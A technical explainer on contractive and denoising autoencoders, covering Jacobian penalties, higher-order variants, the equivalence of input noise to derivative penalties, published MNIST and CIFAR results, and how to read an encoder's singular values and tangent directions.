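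Sparse autoencoders are contractive largely as a side effect of sparsity. They push most units towards an output of 0, where the sigmoid is flat, so most rows of the Jacobian are nearly zero even though the objective doesn't penalise derivatives. The CAE's penalty is low at both flat ends of the sigmoid, so most of its units output values close to either 0 or 1. Bengio and colleagues describe this representation as "saturated rather than sparse". The few units between those extremes respond to small changes in the input, and together their weight vectors describe the local directions in which the data vary.

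The effect of the penalty therefore depends on the activation function. For a tanh unit, whose output lies between −1 and 1, the slope is 1 − h² and the same reasoning applies. A rectified linear unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so its slope is either 0 or 1. The penalty is then the sum of ‖W_j‖² over the units that are active at x. A unit's contribution can be reduced only by shrinking its weights or switching it off, because it has no upper flat part where it could be both active and insensitive.

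### Deeper encoders

The formula is cheap because a single layer has one weight matrix and one slope per unit. With two layers, h′ = s(Bx) and h = s(Ah′) (leaving out the offsets), the Jacobian is a product of four matrices,

J_f(x) = D₂ A D₁ B,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices that hold the slopes of the units in each layer. D₁ changes with every example and sits between the two weight matrices, so no one can multiply A by B once and reuse the result. With 784 pixels and two layers of 1,000 units, computing this product directly takes about 784 million multiplications per example, compared with about 1.8 million to encode the image. General software for automatic differentiation can also build the full Jacobian, but it needs one backward pass for each hidden unit or one forward pass for each input.

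The usual remedy in 2011 was to train one layer at a time, as with stacked DAEs. Each layer has its own penalty and reconstruction loss, so each step needs only the single-layer formula, which takes little compute. The stacked encoder's Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, and its norm is at most the product of their norms, so two strongly contractive layers give a strongly contractive encoder.

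The separate penalties can still be a poor substitute for the exact one. Suppose the first layer responds only to one direction of the input, and the second layer responds only to a direction in which h′ never varies. The encoder's output then doesn't change with the input, but the penalty on each layer is still nonzero. Stacking also fixes the first layer's features before the second layer is trained.

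In *Two-Layer Contractive Encodings with Shortcuts for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Schulz, Cho and colleagues (2013) tested whether the exact penalty for two layers is worth using. They built on earlier work in which a one-layer autoencoder failed to find exclusive-or features, which depend on whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They pretrained networks on MNIST, fine-tuned them with 1,200 labelled digits, and averaged the test error over ten draws of the labelled set. Without pretraining, the error was 13.27%. Two stacked CAEs reduced it to 8.77%. The exact two-layer penalty gave 8.99%, slightly worse than the 8.84% from pretraining the same network without the penalty.

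Schulz and colleagues attribute this to difficult optimisation. They added direct connections from the input to the second layer and adjusted the hidden units so that these connections carried the linear part of the mapping. With these changes, the exact penalty reached 8.70%, the best result. However, its advantage over stacking is far smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.4 between draws, which suggests that the exact penalty offers little over stacking for a two-layer network.

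Another option is to train all the layers together and estimate the norm. The estimate relies on the link, described in the first section, between the Frobenius norm and the average response over random directions. If the components of a random vector v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖Jv‖² is exactly ‖J‖²_F. The appendix to *Estimating the Hessian by Back-propagating Curvature* uses this identity for matrices of second derivatives, but it holds for any matrix. Automatic differentiation computes Jv without building J, using about as much computation as a few passes through the encoder. The estimate is correct on average even with a single v per example.

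However, a single draw can be far off. For the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.1 from the first section, the true value is 9.01, but with Gaussian v the standard deviation of a single estimate is about 12.7. The error is largest when a few singular values dominate, which is the pattern a CAE should produce. Training averages over many examples and steps, so this noise matters less there than when measuring one point accurately.

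### The 2011 results

Rifai and colleagues compared the CAE with other ways of pretraining a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They fine-tuned each network with labels after pretraining. All the autoencoders had sigmoid units, tied weights and a cross-entropy loss. The comparison also included a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a probabilistic model with one hidden layer.

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-bw, a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) describe the data in an earlier technical report on the same experiments, *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*. They used 50,000 MNIST digits for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing, and computed the grey values in CIFAR-bw as a weighted sum of red, green and blue.

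The table shows the test error after fine-tuning and two measurements taken before fine-tuning. The first is the average norm ‖J_f(x)‖_F on the validation set, divided by the CAE's value. The second is the average share of saturated units, those with an output below 0.05 or above 0.95.

| Data and model | Test error (%) | Jacobian norm relative to the CAE | Saturated units (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
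| MNIST: CAE | 1.14 | 1 | 86 |
| MNIST: DAE, Gaussian noise | 1.18 | 1.2 | 18 |
| MNIST: RBM | 1.30 | 3.4 | 79 |
| MNIST: DAE, masking noise | 1.57 | 10.8 | 68 |
| MNIST: autoencoder with weight decay | 1.68 | 6.8 | 13 |
| MNIST: ordinary autoencoder | 1.78 | 24 | 50 |
| CIFAR-bw: CAE | 47.86 | 1 | 86 |
| CIFAR-bw: DAE, masking noise | 49.03 | 2.0 | 81 |
| CIFAR-bw: DAE, Gaussian noise | 54.81 | 2.1 | 20 |
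| CIFAR-bw: autoencoder with weight decay | 55.03 | 14.5 | 23 |
| CIFAR-bw: ordinary autoencoder | 55.47 | 18.7 | 23 |

On MNIST, the CAE misclassified only four fewer of the 10,000 test digits than the Gaussian DAE, which is no real difference. It misclassified 64 fewer than the ordinary autoencoder. On CIFAR-bw, the CAE's error rate was 1.17 percentage points lower than that of the better of the two DAEs. Modern networks make far fewer errors on both tasks.

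The saturation column confirms that the penalty drives units to the flat parts of the sigmoid, but more saturation doesn't always mean lower sensitivity. On MNIST, only 18% of the Gaussian DAE's units were saturated, yet its norm was almost as small as the CAE's. The ordinary autoencoder had the largest norm of all, even though half its units were saturated. A few unsaturated units with large weights can account for most of the norm.

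Rifai and colleagues concluded that the norm before fine-tuning correlates strongly with the final error. The overall trend supports this, with exceptions. On MNIST, the autoencoder with weight decay had a smaller norm than the masking DAE but a higher error. On CIFAR-bw, the two DAEs had nearly equal norms, but their errors differed by almost six points. With five or six models per data set, the correlation can't establish that lower sensitivity caused the better classification.

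Fine-tuning also drops the contractive penalty, so the final network may be more sensitive to small input changes than the pretrained encoder. The experiments, like those with DAEs, used only unaltered test images and did not measure this sensitivity.

Two stacked CAEs had mixed results compared with the three-layer networks of Vincent and colleagues. The next table gives test errors in per cent on the tasks with 10,000 or fewer training images. The DAEs used masking noise, and the deep belief networks are stacks of RBMs.

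| Task | CAE, 1 layer | CAE, 2 layers | DAE, 3 layers | Deep belief network, 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small training set | 2.83 | 2.48 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| Rotated digits | 11.59 | 9.66 | 9.53 | 10.30 |
| Digits on random pixels | 13.57 | 10.90 | 10.30 | 6.73 |
| Digits on photographs | 16.70 | 15.50 | 16.68 | 16.31 |
| Rotated digits on photographs | 48.10 | 45.23 | 43.76 | 47.39 |
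| Tall or wide rectangles | 1.48 | 1.21 | 1.99 | 2.60 |
| Rectangles filled with photographs | 21.86 | 21.54 | 21.59 | 22.50 |

The two-layer CAE clearly beat the DAE on three tasks: the small MNIST set, digits on photographs and plain rectangles. It clearly lost on two, where the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap: digits on random pixels and rotated digits on photographs. On the other two tasks, the difference was within the margin of error. The CAE used one layer fewer than the DAE, which counts in its favour.

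DAEs worked better with salt-and-pepper noise and emphasis than with masking noise. With those settings, the DAEs of Vincent and colleagues had already clearly outperformed the two-layer CAE on both rotated digits and random backgrounds. The CAE was therefore competitive in 2011, and better on some kinds of image, but it did not replace denoising.

### Penalising changes in the Jacobian

The first-order penalty is silent about everything beyond the immediate neighbourhood of a training point. To extend its reach, Rifai, Mesnil and colleagues (2011), in *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder*, added a term that compares the Jacobian at x with the Jacobian at a randomly shifted point. The objective of this version, the CAE+H, is

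Σ_x [ L(x, g(f(x))) + λ‖J_f(x)‖²_F + γ E‖J_f(x) − J_f(x + ε)‖²_F ],

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and γ sets the strength of the new term. Training estimates the average over ε from a few random draws at each step. The decoder still reconstructs from the clean x, so the shift affects only the penalty.

If the first term keeps the Jacobian small at x and the new term keeps it from changing between x and x + ε, the Jacobian must also be small at x + ε. The new term alone doesn't make an encoder insensitive. A linear encoder has the same Jacobian everywhere, so the new term is zero however large the weights are.

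For one sigmoid layer, the extra term is cheap. The Jacobians at x and x + ε contain the same weights and differ only in the slopes, so their squared distance is

Σ_j (h_j(1 − h_j) − h̃_j(1 − h̃_j))² ‖W_j‖², with h̃ = f(x + ε).

Each draw of ε requires one more pass through the encoder. The unit h = sigmoid(20x − 10) from the first section illustrates the effect of the new term. At x = 0, the first-order penalty is the unit's squared derivative, only about 0.0000008, but at x = 0.3 the derivative is 0.35. A draw of ε = 0.3 would therefore contribute about 0.12 to the new term, some 150,000 times the first-order penalty.

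How often such a shift occurs depends on σ. With σ = 0.1, a shift of at least 0.3 in that direction happens about once in 740 draws. As with the noise of a DAE, a random shift in many dimensions is long overall but has a standard deviation of only σ along any one weight vector. The unit with output 0.99 and ‖W_j‖ = 2 reaches the steepest point of its sigmoid after a step of 2.3 against its weight vector, or 4.6 standard deviations if σ = 0.5. The CAE+H thus extends the flat region in typical directions, but an adversary who moves directly towards the steep region can still reach it with a smaller step than random noise would need.

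When σ is very small, the change in the Jacobian is nearly linear in ε. The new term then approaches σ² times the summed squares of the encoder's second derivatives, which form the Hessian. *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder* describes the term as a penalty on curvature. Because the term scales with σ², reducing σ requires a larger γ to keep the penalty equally strong.

The appendix to *Estimating the Hessian by Back-propagating Curvature* criticises the use of finite differences here as unreliable, and proposes computing the product of the Hessian and a random vector exactly. This is better for measuring the Hessian at x, but it would defeat part of the purpose of the CAE+H. An exact second derivative, like the first, describes only a single point, and both are close to zero when the hidden units are deeply saturated. Bengio and colleagues describe the finite-difference version as penalising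 all the higher derivatives, which makes it sensitive to the encoder's behaviour away from x.

### What the higher-order version achieved

The abstract of *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder* reports better results than earlier methods for initialising deep networks. *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, a companion work by Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues, gives detailed figures. On the full MNIST training set, a network with two layers of 2,000 units, pretrained as CAE+Hs, had a test error of 1.04%, compared with 1.60% for a neural network without pretraining and 1.17% for a deep belief network. A simple convolutional network, which has knowledge about images built into its architecture, did better at 0.95%.

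These experiments don't include a first-order CAE of the same size. The 1.14% error in the earlier work came from a single layer of 1,000 units, so the improvement to 1.04%, a difference of only ten test digits, could be due to the extra layer, the extra width or the new penalty.

Pretraining helped much more when labels were scarce. Rifai and colleagues trained a one-layer CAE+H on all the MNIST training images without labels, then fine-tuned it on a small labelled subset. With 100 labels the error was 13.47%, compared with 25.81% for a network without pretraining and 16.81% for the best of the other methods they listed. With 3,000 labels the gap was smaller, with errors of 3.22% with pretraining and 6.04% without it. At 600 labels, two other methods that also used unlabelled images had slightly lower error than the CAE+H.

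One experiment tested the CAE's features without fine-tuning. It compared them with the raw inputs in a nearest-neighbour classifier with 1,000 labelled examples, which gives each test example the label of the most similar training examples. On MNIST, the features raised accuracy from 86.9% to 90.55% with one layer and 91.15% with two. On CIFAR-10, they lowered it from 25.4% to 25.1%. On a data set of forest types described by map data, they lowered it from 70.2% to 69.54% with one layer and 67.45% with two. Of the three data sets, contraction without labels helped only on MNIST, apparently because the variation it suppressed there was irrelevant to the class.

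Rifai and colleagues also used the trained encoder to find directions that a classifier should ignore. At each training image, they took the leading singular vectors of the encoder's Jacobian, which are the input directions to which reconstruction had kept the encoder most sensitive. On MNIST, these mostly corresponded to small shifts and rotations of the digit. While fine-tuning the classifier on labels, they penalised its response to steps along these vectors u by adding the sum of ‖J_o(x)u‖² to the loss, where J_o is the Jacobian of the classifier's output. This lowered the error from 13.47% to 12.03% with 100 labels, from 3.22% to 2.57% with 3,000, and from 1.04% to 0.81% with the full training set and the two-layer network.

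## Where the two methods agree and where they differ

A DAE samples noise and a CAE computes derivatives, but weak Gaussian noise has nearly the same effect on training as a derivative penalty. The argument for this predates both methods and applies to any network trained on noisy inputs.

### What input noise adds to a loss

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considered a network with output y(x) and target t that trains on squared error. Each input carries noise ε, which has mean 0 and variance σ² in every coordinate, independently. For a single output, a Taylor expansion gives

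y(x + ε) = y(x) + ∇y · ε + ½ εᵀHε + …,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at x. Subtracting t and squaring gives, up to second order in ε,

(y − t)² + 2(y − t) ∇y · ε + (∇y · ε)² + (y − t) εᵀHε.

The next step is to average over the noise. The second term disappears because ε has mean 0. The average of εεᵀ is σ² times the identity matrix, so the third term becomes σ²‖∇y‖² and the fourth becomes σ²(y − t)Δy, where the Laplacian Δy is the sum of the second derivatives ∂²y/∂x_i². The average loss is therefore

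E[(y(x + ε) − t)²] ≈ (y − t)² + σ²‖∇y‖² + σ²(y − t)Δy.

(Bishop's paper prints the last term with an extra factor of ½, which does not affect the conclusion.)

The gradient term is a Tikhonov smoothness penalty. The curvature term is harder to use because it has no lower bound, so training directly on the expanded loss could reduce the loss by making this term ever more negative. Bishop's main result is that the curvature term is negligible at the minimum when the noise is weak. Without noise, the best y(x) is the mean of the targets that occur at x, and weak noise shifts it by order σ². The average of y − t at each x is then also of order σ², which makes the curvature term of order σ⁴.

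Individual errors can be large even when they average to zero. Suppose the target at some x is 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. The best output is 0.7, which gives an error of −0.3 in 70% of cases and 0.7 in the other 30%.

The result requires a network flexible enough to reach the mean of the targets, and even then the two losses share a minimiser only to order σ². The losses can differ away from the minimum, so the equivalence doesn't describe every step of training.

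With the cross-entropy loss, which the original DAEs used on MNIST, the same argument gives a penalty of ‖∇y‖² / (y(1 − y)) instead of ‖∇y‖². The weight on the squared slope is 4 at an output of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01, so noise penalises a given slope much more when the output is close to 0 or 1.

In *Adding noise to the input of a model*, Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) extended the expansion to higher orders. They also controlled the strength of the second-derivative penalty separately, by penalising the Jacobian at corrupted inputs. The higher-order CAE of the same year uses a similar idea.

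### The same expansion for a denoising autoencoder

In a DAE the target is the clean input x, and the output r(x) has as many components as x. Adding up the expansion over the components gives

E‖r(x + ε) − x‖² ≈ ‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖J_r(x)‖²_F + σ²(r(x) − x) · Δr(x),

where Δr is the vector of the components' Laplacians.

Alain and Bengio drop the last term in their Proposition 1, on the assumption that r(x) approaches x as σ goes to 0. This is reasonable for a flexible network, since copying becomes the best solution once there is no noise left to remove. By the score formula in the section on training DAEs, r(x) − x is itself of order σ² for the best denoiser, so its product with σ² is negligible. What remains is

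L_DAE ≈ E[ ‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖J_r(x)‖²_F ].

This is the CAE's objective with λ = σ², except that it penalises the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction rather than the encoder's. Alain and Bengio call an autoencoder trained directly on this expression a reconstruction contractive autoencoder (RCAE). Because J_r is the product J_g J_f, an RCAE can lower its penalty by flattening either the decoder or the encoder.

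In the one-dimensional numerical check described earlier, Alain and Bengio found that the RCAE's best r was close to the DAE's and approached the same score formula as σ fell. They also proved that the RCAE's best r has the Jacobian

J_r*(x) = I + σ²∇²log p(x) + terms that shrink faster than σ².

The Jacobian stays close to the identity along the data manifold, where the log-density hardly curves, and shrinks across the manifold, where the log-density falls off sharply and its second derivative is strongly negative.

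The proof assumes that the data density is smooth and positive everywhere, and without this the two methods can disagree. For data at only +1 and −1, the best denoiser is tanh(x/σ²), which rises most steeply midway between the two points. The RCAE loss, however, is exactly zero for any smooth curve that passes through both points with zero slope, wherever the curve rises in between. Real training sets are also finite, so a penalty applied only at the training points leaves a flexible network similarly unconstrained between them.

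The curvature term doesn't always drop out. Zou, Huang and Jiang (2026), in *Noise-Regularized Training for Learned Image Compression*, added Gaussian noise to the inputs of learned image codecs, which are autoencoders whose loss also penalises the number of bits needed to store h. A lossy codec can't reproduce x exactly, so r(x) − x remains nonzero as σ shrinks, and the curvature term, which can have either sign, remains too. The same should hold for any autoencoder whose code is too narrow to reproduce x accurately.

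Unlike a plain DAE's loss, the codec's loss has a storage term that depends directly on h, so noise in the input penalises the encoder's own Jacobian as well as that of r. Zou and colleagues tested this by nudging 24 photographs in 64 random directions at eight quality settings and recording the largest response. Training with noise reduced that response by an average of 12.0% for the encoder and 8.4% for the whole codec. But the largest response among 64 random directions can be far below the true worst case, so this is evidence about typical sensitivity.

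The noise that worked best was also large. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Zou and colleagues got the largest saving in file size for one codec, 0.90%, when the maximum σ started at 0.5 and decayed towards zero. Starting at 0.125 made no difference. A second-order expansion can hardly be accurate at σ = 0.5, so it explains the early part of this training only loosely.

### Linear autoencoders

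If r is linear, its second and higher derivatives are zero, so the expansion is exact for noise of any size and the two methods can be compared without approximation. Suppose the data have variance 4 along one direction and 0.01 across it, and σ² = λ = 0.25.

Let a be the fraction of a movement that survives reconstruction in a direction with variance v. The DAE's loss in that direction is

(1 − a)²v + σ²a²,

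which has its minimum at a = v/(v + σ²). This is the factor already given for the best denoiser of Gaussian data, so the DAE keeps the same 94% of a movement along the first direction and 4% of one across it.

In a linear CAE with tied weights, the encoder and the decoder both multiply by w, so a = w² and the contractive penalty λw² equals λa. The loss is

(1 − a)²v + λa,

which has its minimum at a = 1 − λ/(2v), or at a = 0 if that value is negative. The CAE keeps 97% of a movement along the first direction and nothing across it.

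The difference comes from how the penalties behave near a = 0. The DAE's penalty is proportional to a², so keeping a very small part of a direction costs almost nothing, and the best a is never zero. The CAE's penalty rises at the constant rate λ, while the reconstruction error falls at a rate of at most 2v. Any direction with variance below λ/2, here 0.125, isn't worth keeping at all. The two methods keep the same share when v = σ² = λ:

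| Variance of the data | Kept by the DAE | Kept by the CAE |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 97% |
| 1 | 80% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 38% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 0% |

Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, derive both solutions for linear networks in general. They penalise the encoder and decoder weights equally, so their coefficient is half of λ, and they prove that the encoder and decoder are then transposes of each other at every minimum. A weight penalty on the decoder therefore prevents a linear network from lowering the contractive penalty just by shrinking the code, even if the weights are not tied.

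The loss of a linear DAE depends only on the product of the encoder and decoder matrices, so multiplying the representation h by any invertible matrix and undoing this in the decoder leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore determines how sensitive the reconstruction r is in each direction, but not how sensitive the encoder is. The CAE's loss stays the same only if the matrix rotates or reflects h, which doesn't change distances between representations.

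Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, describe input noise as weight decay whose strength adapts to each direction. To match the DAE in the example, the CAE would need λ = 0.47 along the first direction and λ = 0.019 across it, so no single λ can match it in both directions. Pretorius and colleagues also found that, starting from small weights, weight decay delays learning in every direction, while noise causes no delay. The DAE still trained faster when they tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

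The example also shows how restrictive the small-noise limit is. For Gaussian data, the Jacobian formula from the RCAE proof gives 1 − σ²/v. Along the first direction this is 0.9375, close to the exact value of 0.941. Perpendicular to it, the formula gives −24, while the exact value is 0.04. The approximation requires σ² to be much smaller than the variance in every direction, but data close to a manifold have almost no variance perpendicular to it. Alain and Bengio call the reliance on vanishing noise "troubling".

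### A threshold that the derivatives miss

The small-noise limit can fail for nonlinear networks in another way. For example, an output unit sigmoid(50(x − 0.2)) might be trained to output 0 at the training point x = 0. Its slope there is about 0.002, so it looks insensitive, but increasing x by 0.4 raises its output to almost 1.

For noise with σ = 0.1, the gradient and curvature terms together predict that the loss will rise by about 0.0000001. But the threshold at 0.2 is only two standard deviations away, and the noise crosses it in about 2% of draws. Averaged over all draws, the squared error is about 0.017, more than 100,000 times the prediction. Nearly all of this error comes from the rare draws that reach the steep part of the sigmoid, and the derivatives at x = 0 give almost no information about that part.

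Suppose there is a second training point at x = 1, where the unit should output 1. Moving the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 removes almost all of the denoising loss, so training a DAE strongly favours the move. The contractive penalty on the same unit would fall by only about 0.000005, because it barely depends on where the threshold lies between the two points, provided the unit is saturated at both. After the move, an attacker starting from x = 0 needs a step of at least 0.5, rather than 0.2, to reach the threshold and switch the unit on.

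The DAE's loss also affects the threshold only when the noise can reach it. At σ = 0.02, the original threshold would be ten standard deviations away, and in practice no draw would reach it. The loss would then do as little to move the threshold as the contractive penalty does.

Networks of rectified linear units have a similar problem. Bauer and Müller (2025) point out in *Noise & Pattern* that the curvature term is zero wherever such a network is linear. This holds only until the noise crosses into the next linear piece, where the slope may be very different.

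### Moving the noise inside the network

Noise can be added to an autoencoder's hidden units, before or after the activation function, as well as to its input. *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli, 2014) derives the penalty for each choice. The table gives these penalties for squared error, a linear decoder and tied weights. W_j is the weight vector of hidden unit j, h_j its output and s_j its slope. The first row is the penalty σ²‖J_r‖²_F from Proposition 1, written out for such a network.

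| Where the noise enters | Resulting penalty | Related method |
|---|---|---|
| Input, variance σ² | σ² Σ_ij s_i s_j (W_i · W_j)² | Denoising |
| Hidden unit, before the activation function, variance σ² | σ² Σ_j s_j² ‖W_j‖² | Contractive |
| Hidden unit's output, variance σ² | σ² Σ_j ‖W_j‖² | Weight decay |
| Hidden unit's output, variance h_j | Σ_j h_j ‖W_j‖² | Sparse |
| Hidden unit's output, randomly set to zero | proportional to Σ_j h_j² ‖W_j‖² | Dropout |

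The penalties for noise on hidden units' outputs are exact, whereas the first two hold only for small noise. The second row equals the CAE's penalty with λ = σ², so sampling the noise is another way to train a CAE approximately. This works only with tied weights, because the noise reaches the loss through the decoder. With separate weights, the penalty would contain the decoder's weight vectors instead of the encoder's.

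The first two rows also show that the denoising penalty, which smooths r, includes a term for every pair of hidden units. This term is large when two sensitive units have similar weight vectors, so it encourages units to detect different things, as Poole and colleagues note. The contractive penalty, which smooths f, treats each unit separately and doesn't discourage duplicates.

Poole and colleagues also compared the methods on MNIST, using 2,000 hidden units and three ways of fine-tuning. The table gives the number of errors on the 10,000 test digits.

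| Fine-tuning | Ordinary autoencoder | DAE | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 164 | 145 | 149 |
| With dropout | 143 | 128 | 109 |
| With Gaussian noise | 147 | 120 | 115 |

Both methods beat the ordinary autoencoder each time, but neither consistently beats the other. The largest gap between them, 19 digits, is not much larger than chance could produce. A DAE with dropout on its hidden units made 99 errors after fine-tuning with dropout, fewer than either method.

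### When the target moves with the noise

Everything so far assumes that the target stays clean. If the same noise is also added to the target, training has a different effect. To first order, the reconstruction error becomes

r(x + ε) − (x + ε) ≈ r(x) − x + (J_r(x) − I)ε,

and averaging its square over the noise gives

‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖J_r(x) − I‖²_F,

plus the same curvature term as before. The penalty now pulls the Jacobian towards the identity instead of zero, so it rewards a network for passing small changes through unaltered. In the linear example, the loss in each direction is (v + σ²)(1 − a)², with its minimum at a = 1. The network keeps 100% of a movement in both directions.

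Bauer and Müller use this effect to find defects in photographs of manufactured products. They insert artificial defects into a normal image, add the same Gaussian noise to the damaged image and the clean target, and train the autoencoder to repair the damage while preserving the noise. At test time, a large difference between an image and its reconstruction indicates a defect, so a network that smoothed away normal detail would raise false alarms. They report that preserving the noise improved both detection and localisation of defects. Their network learns to remove structured damage of the kinds it trained on, but not small random changes.

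Rafae and Landwehr (2026), in *NAE*, derive the same penalty for a family of generative autoencoders that train on slightly noisy data and reconstruct the noisy version. They also cover noise that is stronger in some directions, where the penalty pulls the Jacobian more strongly towards the identity. If h has only d components and x has n, the Jacobian has rank at most d and cannot equal the identity. At best, it preserves d directions, which leaves a penalty of σ²(n − d).

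The code for training a network to denoise can differ by a single line from the code for training it to copy its input. If a program adds noise to a batch of images and then uses the noisy batch as both input and target, it trains an overcomplete network to copy rather than denoise.

### Choosing between them

The table compares a DAE with Gaussian noise and a first-order CAE.

| | DAE | CAE |
|---|---|---|
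| Function it smooths | Reconstruction r | Encoder f |
| Where it measures sensitivity | At random points around each example | At the training examples only |
| Control over smoothing | σ sets both strength and reach | λ sets strength only |
| Share kept by a linear network | v/(v + σ²) | 1 − λ/(2v), or nothing if v < λ/2 |
| How it can fail to smooth h | The decoder does the smoothing | Units saturate, or the code shrinks if weights are untied |
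| Deep encoders | Same procedure | Needs stacking or an estimate of the norm |
| Other disturbances | Any that one can simulate, such as missing pixels | Needs a different penalty |
| Main argument for it | Covers changes of a definite size | Acts on the part that a classifier uses |

Rifai and colleagues prefer to smooth the encoder because a classifier uses only the encoder's output, h. They also expect a penalty on J_r to make optimisation harder. The network can reduce this penalty by making the decoder less responsive to h, but the decoder has to respond to h to reconstruct the input.

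The first reason mattered less in their own single-layer networks with tied weights, where the Gaussian DAE's encoder was almost as insensitive to small input changes as the CAE's on MNIST, though not on the greyscale CIFAR images. It matters more when the decoder is deep and has its own weights.

The main objection to the CAE is still that its penalty covers only infinitesimal changes, and the threshold example shows how much this can leave out. If a classifier must withstand changes of a known size, a DAE trained with noise of about that size along the relevant directions is the more direct choice, provided the encoder is checked separately. One can test whether this difference matters for a particular model by measuring the distances at which the network's derivatives stop predicting its response.

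A designer can also combine the two methods by adding noise to the input and comparing representations instead of reconstructions. For small noise, the penalty E‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖² equals σ²‖J_f(x)‖²_F to second order, with no curvature term, because the difference is zero when ε = 0. For larger noise, it also depends on thresholds some distance from x. If the unit in the threshold example were part of the encoder, this penalty would be about 0.017 at σ = 0.1, compared with a contractive penalty of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for λ = σ². Like the CAE's penalty, it needs tied weights or some other constraint on the scale of h.

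## Measuring which input changes a representation ignores

A designer can find which input changes the encoder f ignores by measuring its response to them after training. The encoder's derivatives at an example give its sensitivity to small changes in each direction, and comparing its outputs for more distant inputs shows how far from the example those derivatives still approximate its response well. A low training loss is not enough to identify the ignored changes, because a DAE can reach a low loss with a sensitive encoder if its decoder removes the noise, and a CAE's penalty combines the sensitivity in all directions into one number per training point.

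### Reading the singular values

The first step is to compute the Jacobian J_f(x) at a set of validation examples. Its singular value decomposition ranks the input directions by how strongly they move h.

The full list of singular values, called the spectrum, contains information that the Frobenius norm loses. Suppose one encoder's Jacobian has one singular value of 3 and 99 of 0.1, while another's has 100 of 0.316. The squared Frobenius norm is about 10 for both, so the contractive penalty is the same. But the first encoder responds strongly to changes in one input direction and barely to the rest, while the second responds weakly to all of them.

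If the data near x vary in k directions, reconstruction should keep k singular values large while the penalty shrinks the others. The number of large values would then give the local dimension of the data manifold. Rifai and colleagues also take a small singular value to mean that the data density implied by the model drops quickly in the corresponding direction, and a large one to mean that it stays high.

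*Contractive Auto-Encoders: Explicit Invariance During Feature Extraction* (2011) averages the singular values of each encoder's Jacobian over the greyscale CIFAR-bw validation images. The CAE had the fewest large singular values and the steepest decline, followed by the DAE. Ordinary autoencoders, with or without weight decay, did not show this concentration in a few large values. The result is consistent with the idea that the need to reconstruct the input keeps the encoder sensitive to a few directions while the penalty contracts the rest. However, nobody knows the true dimension of a manifold of photographs, so there is no correct number of large singular values to compare with. An average spectrum also doesn't show whether the sensitive directions are the right ones.

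The absolute size of the singular values means little, because multiplying h by a constant scales them all equally. Comparing two encoders therefore requires putting their spectra on a common scale, for example by dividing each spectrum by its largest value.

### Using the leading directions as tangents

In *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, Rifai and colleagues examined the directions themselves. On MNIST, the leading singular vectors looked like small shifts and rotations, as tangents to the manifold should. On CIFAR-10, they seemed to correspond to changes in parts of objects. On news articles, represented as word frequencies, they corresponded to adding or removing groups of similar words.

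The small singular values are never exactly zero, so one has to choose how many vectors to keep. Rifai and colleagues chose the number by validation error, and their best MNIST classifier used 15 tangents per image out of 784 possible directions.

They also tested the tangents with a nearest-neighbour classifier that used tangent distance instead of ordinary distance. The tangent distance between two images is the shortest distance between the two planes that their tangents span. If two images differ by 3 along a shared tangent and by 1 across it, their ordinary distance is about 3.2 but their tangent distance is 1. Two copies of a digit at slightly different heights therefore have a small tangent distance.

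With 1,000 labelled examples, tangent distance raised accuracy from 86.9% to 88.7% on MNIST, from 25.4% to 26.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.2% to 71.0% on the forest data. The gains were small, but replacing the raw inputs with the CAE's features had lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the forest data. The encoder had apparently found useful directions in those two data sets even though its features did not help this classifier.

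This is possible because a classifier should ignore many of the directions to which a CAE is most sensitive, such as those that shift a digit. Training the manifold tangent classifier therefore penalises its response to these directions. On a larger version of the forest task, a four-layer network with this penalty had an error of 3.13%, against 3.46% for the previous best method.

### Walking along the manifold

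If the leading directions really are tangents, small steps along them should lead to other plausible examples. Rifai, Bengio and colleagues (2012), in *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders*, used this idea to generate images. Starting from some x, their procedure repeats these steps:

1. Compute h = f(x) and the Jacobian J at x.
2. Draw a small Gaussian vector ε with one component per hidden unit.
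3. Decode h + JJᵀε to get the next x.

Multiplying ε by Jᵀ turns it into a change in the input, and multiplying the result by J gives the encoder's linear response to that change. Each multiplication scales a direction by its singular value, so together they scale it by the square of that value. A direction with singular value 3 therefore gets a step 900 times as large as one with singular value 0.1. The walk stays mostly on the manifold, and the decoder tends to correct small departures because it was trained to produce outputs close to the training data.

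As a control, Rifai and colleagues replaced JJᵀε with noise of equal strength in every hidden direction, and concluded that using the Jacobian was critical to sample quality. They also fitted a smooth density to 10,000 generated images and computed the log-likelihood of real test images under it. On photographs of faces, a two-layer CAE scored 2,110, higher than a deep belief network's 1,909. On MNIST, the deep belief network did better, scoring 138 to the CAE's 121.

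In the same work, Rifai and colleagues measured sensitivity to deformations of a definite size. They slightly shifted, scaled, rotated or slanted MNIST digits at random and recorded the squared change in each hidden unit's output. To put all units on the same scale, they divided this change by the variance of the unit's output over the data set, then averaged the result over the 20% of units with the highest variance.

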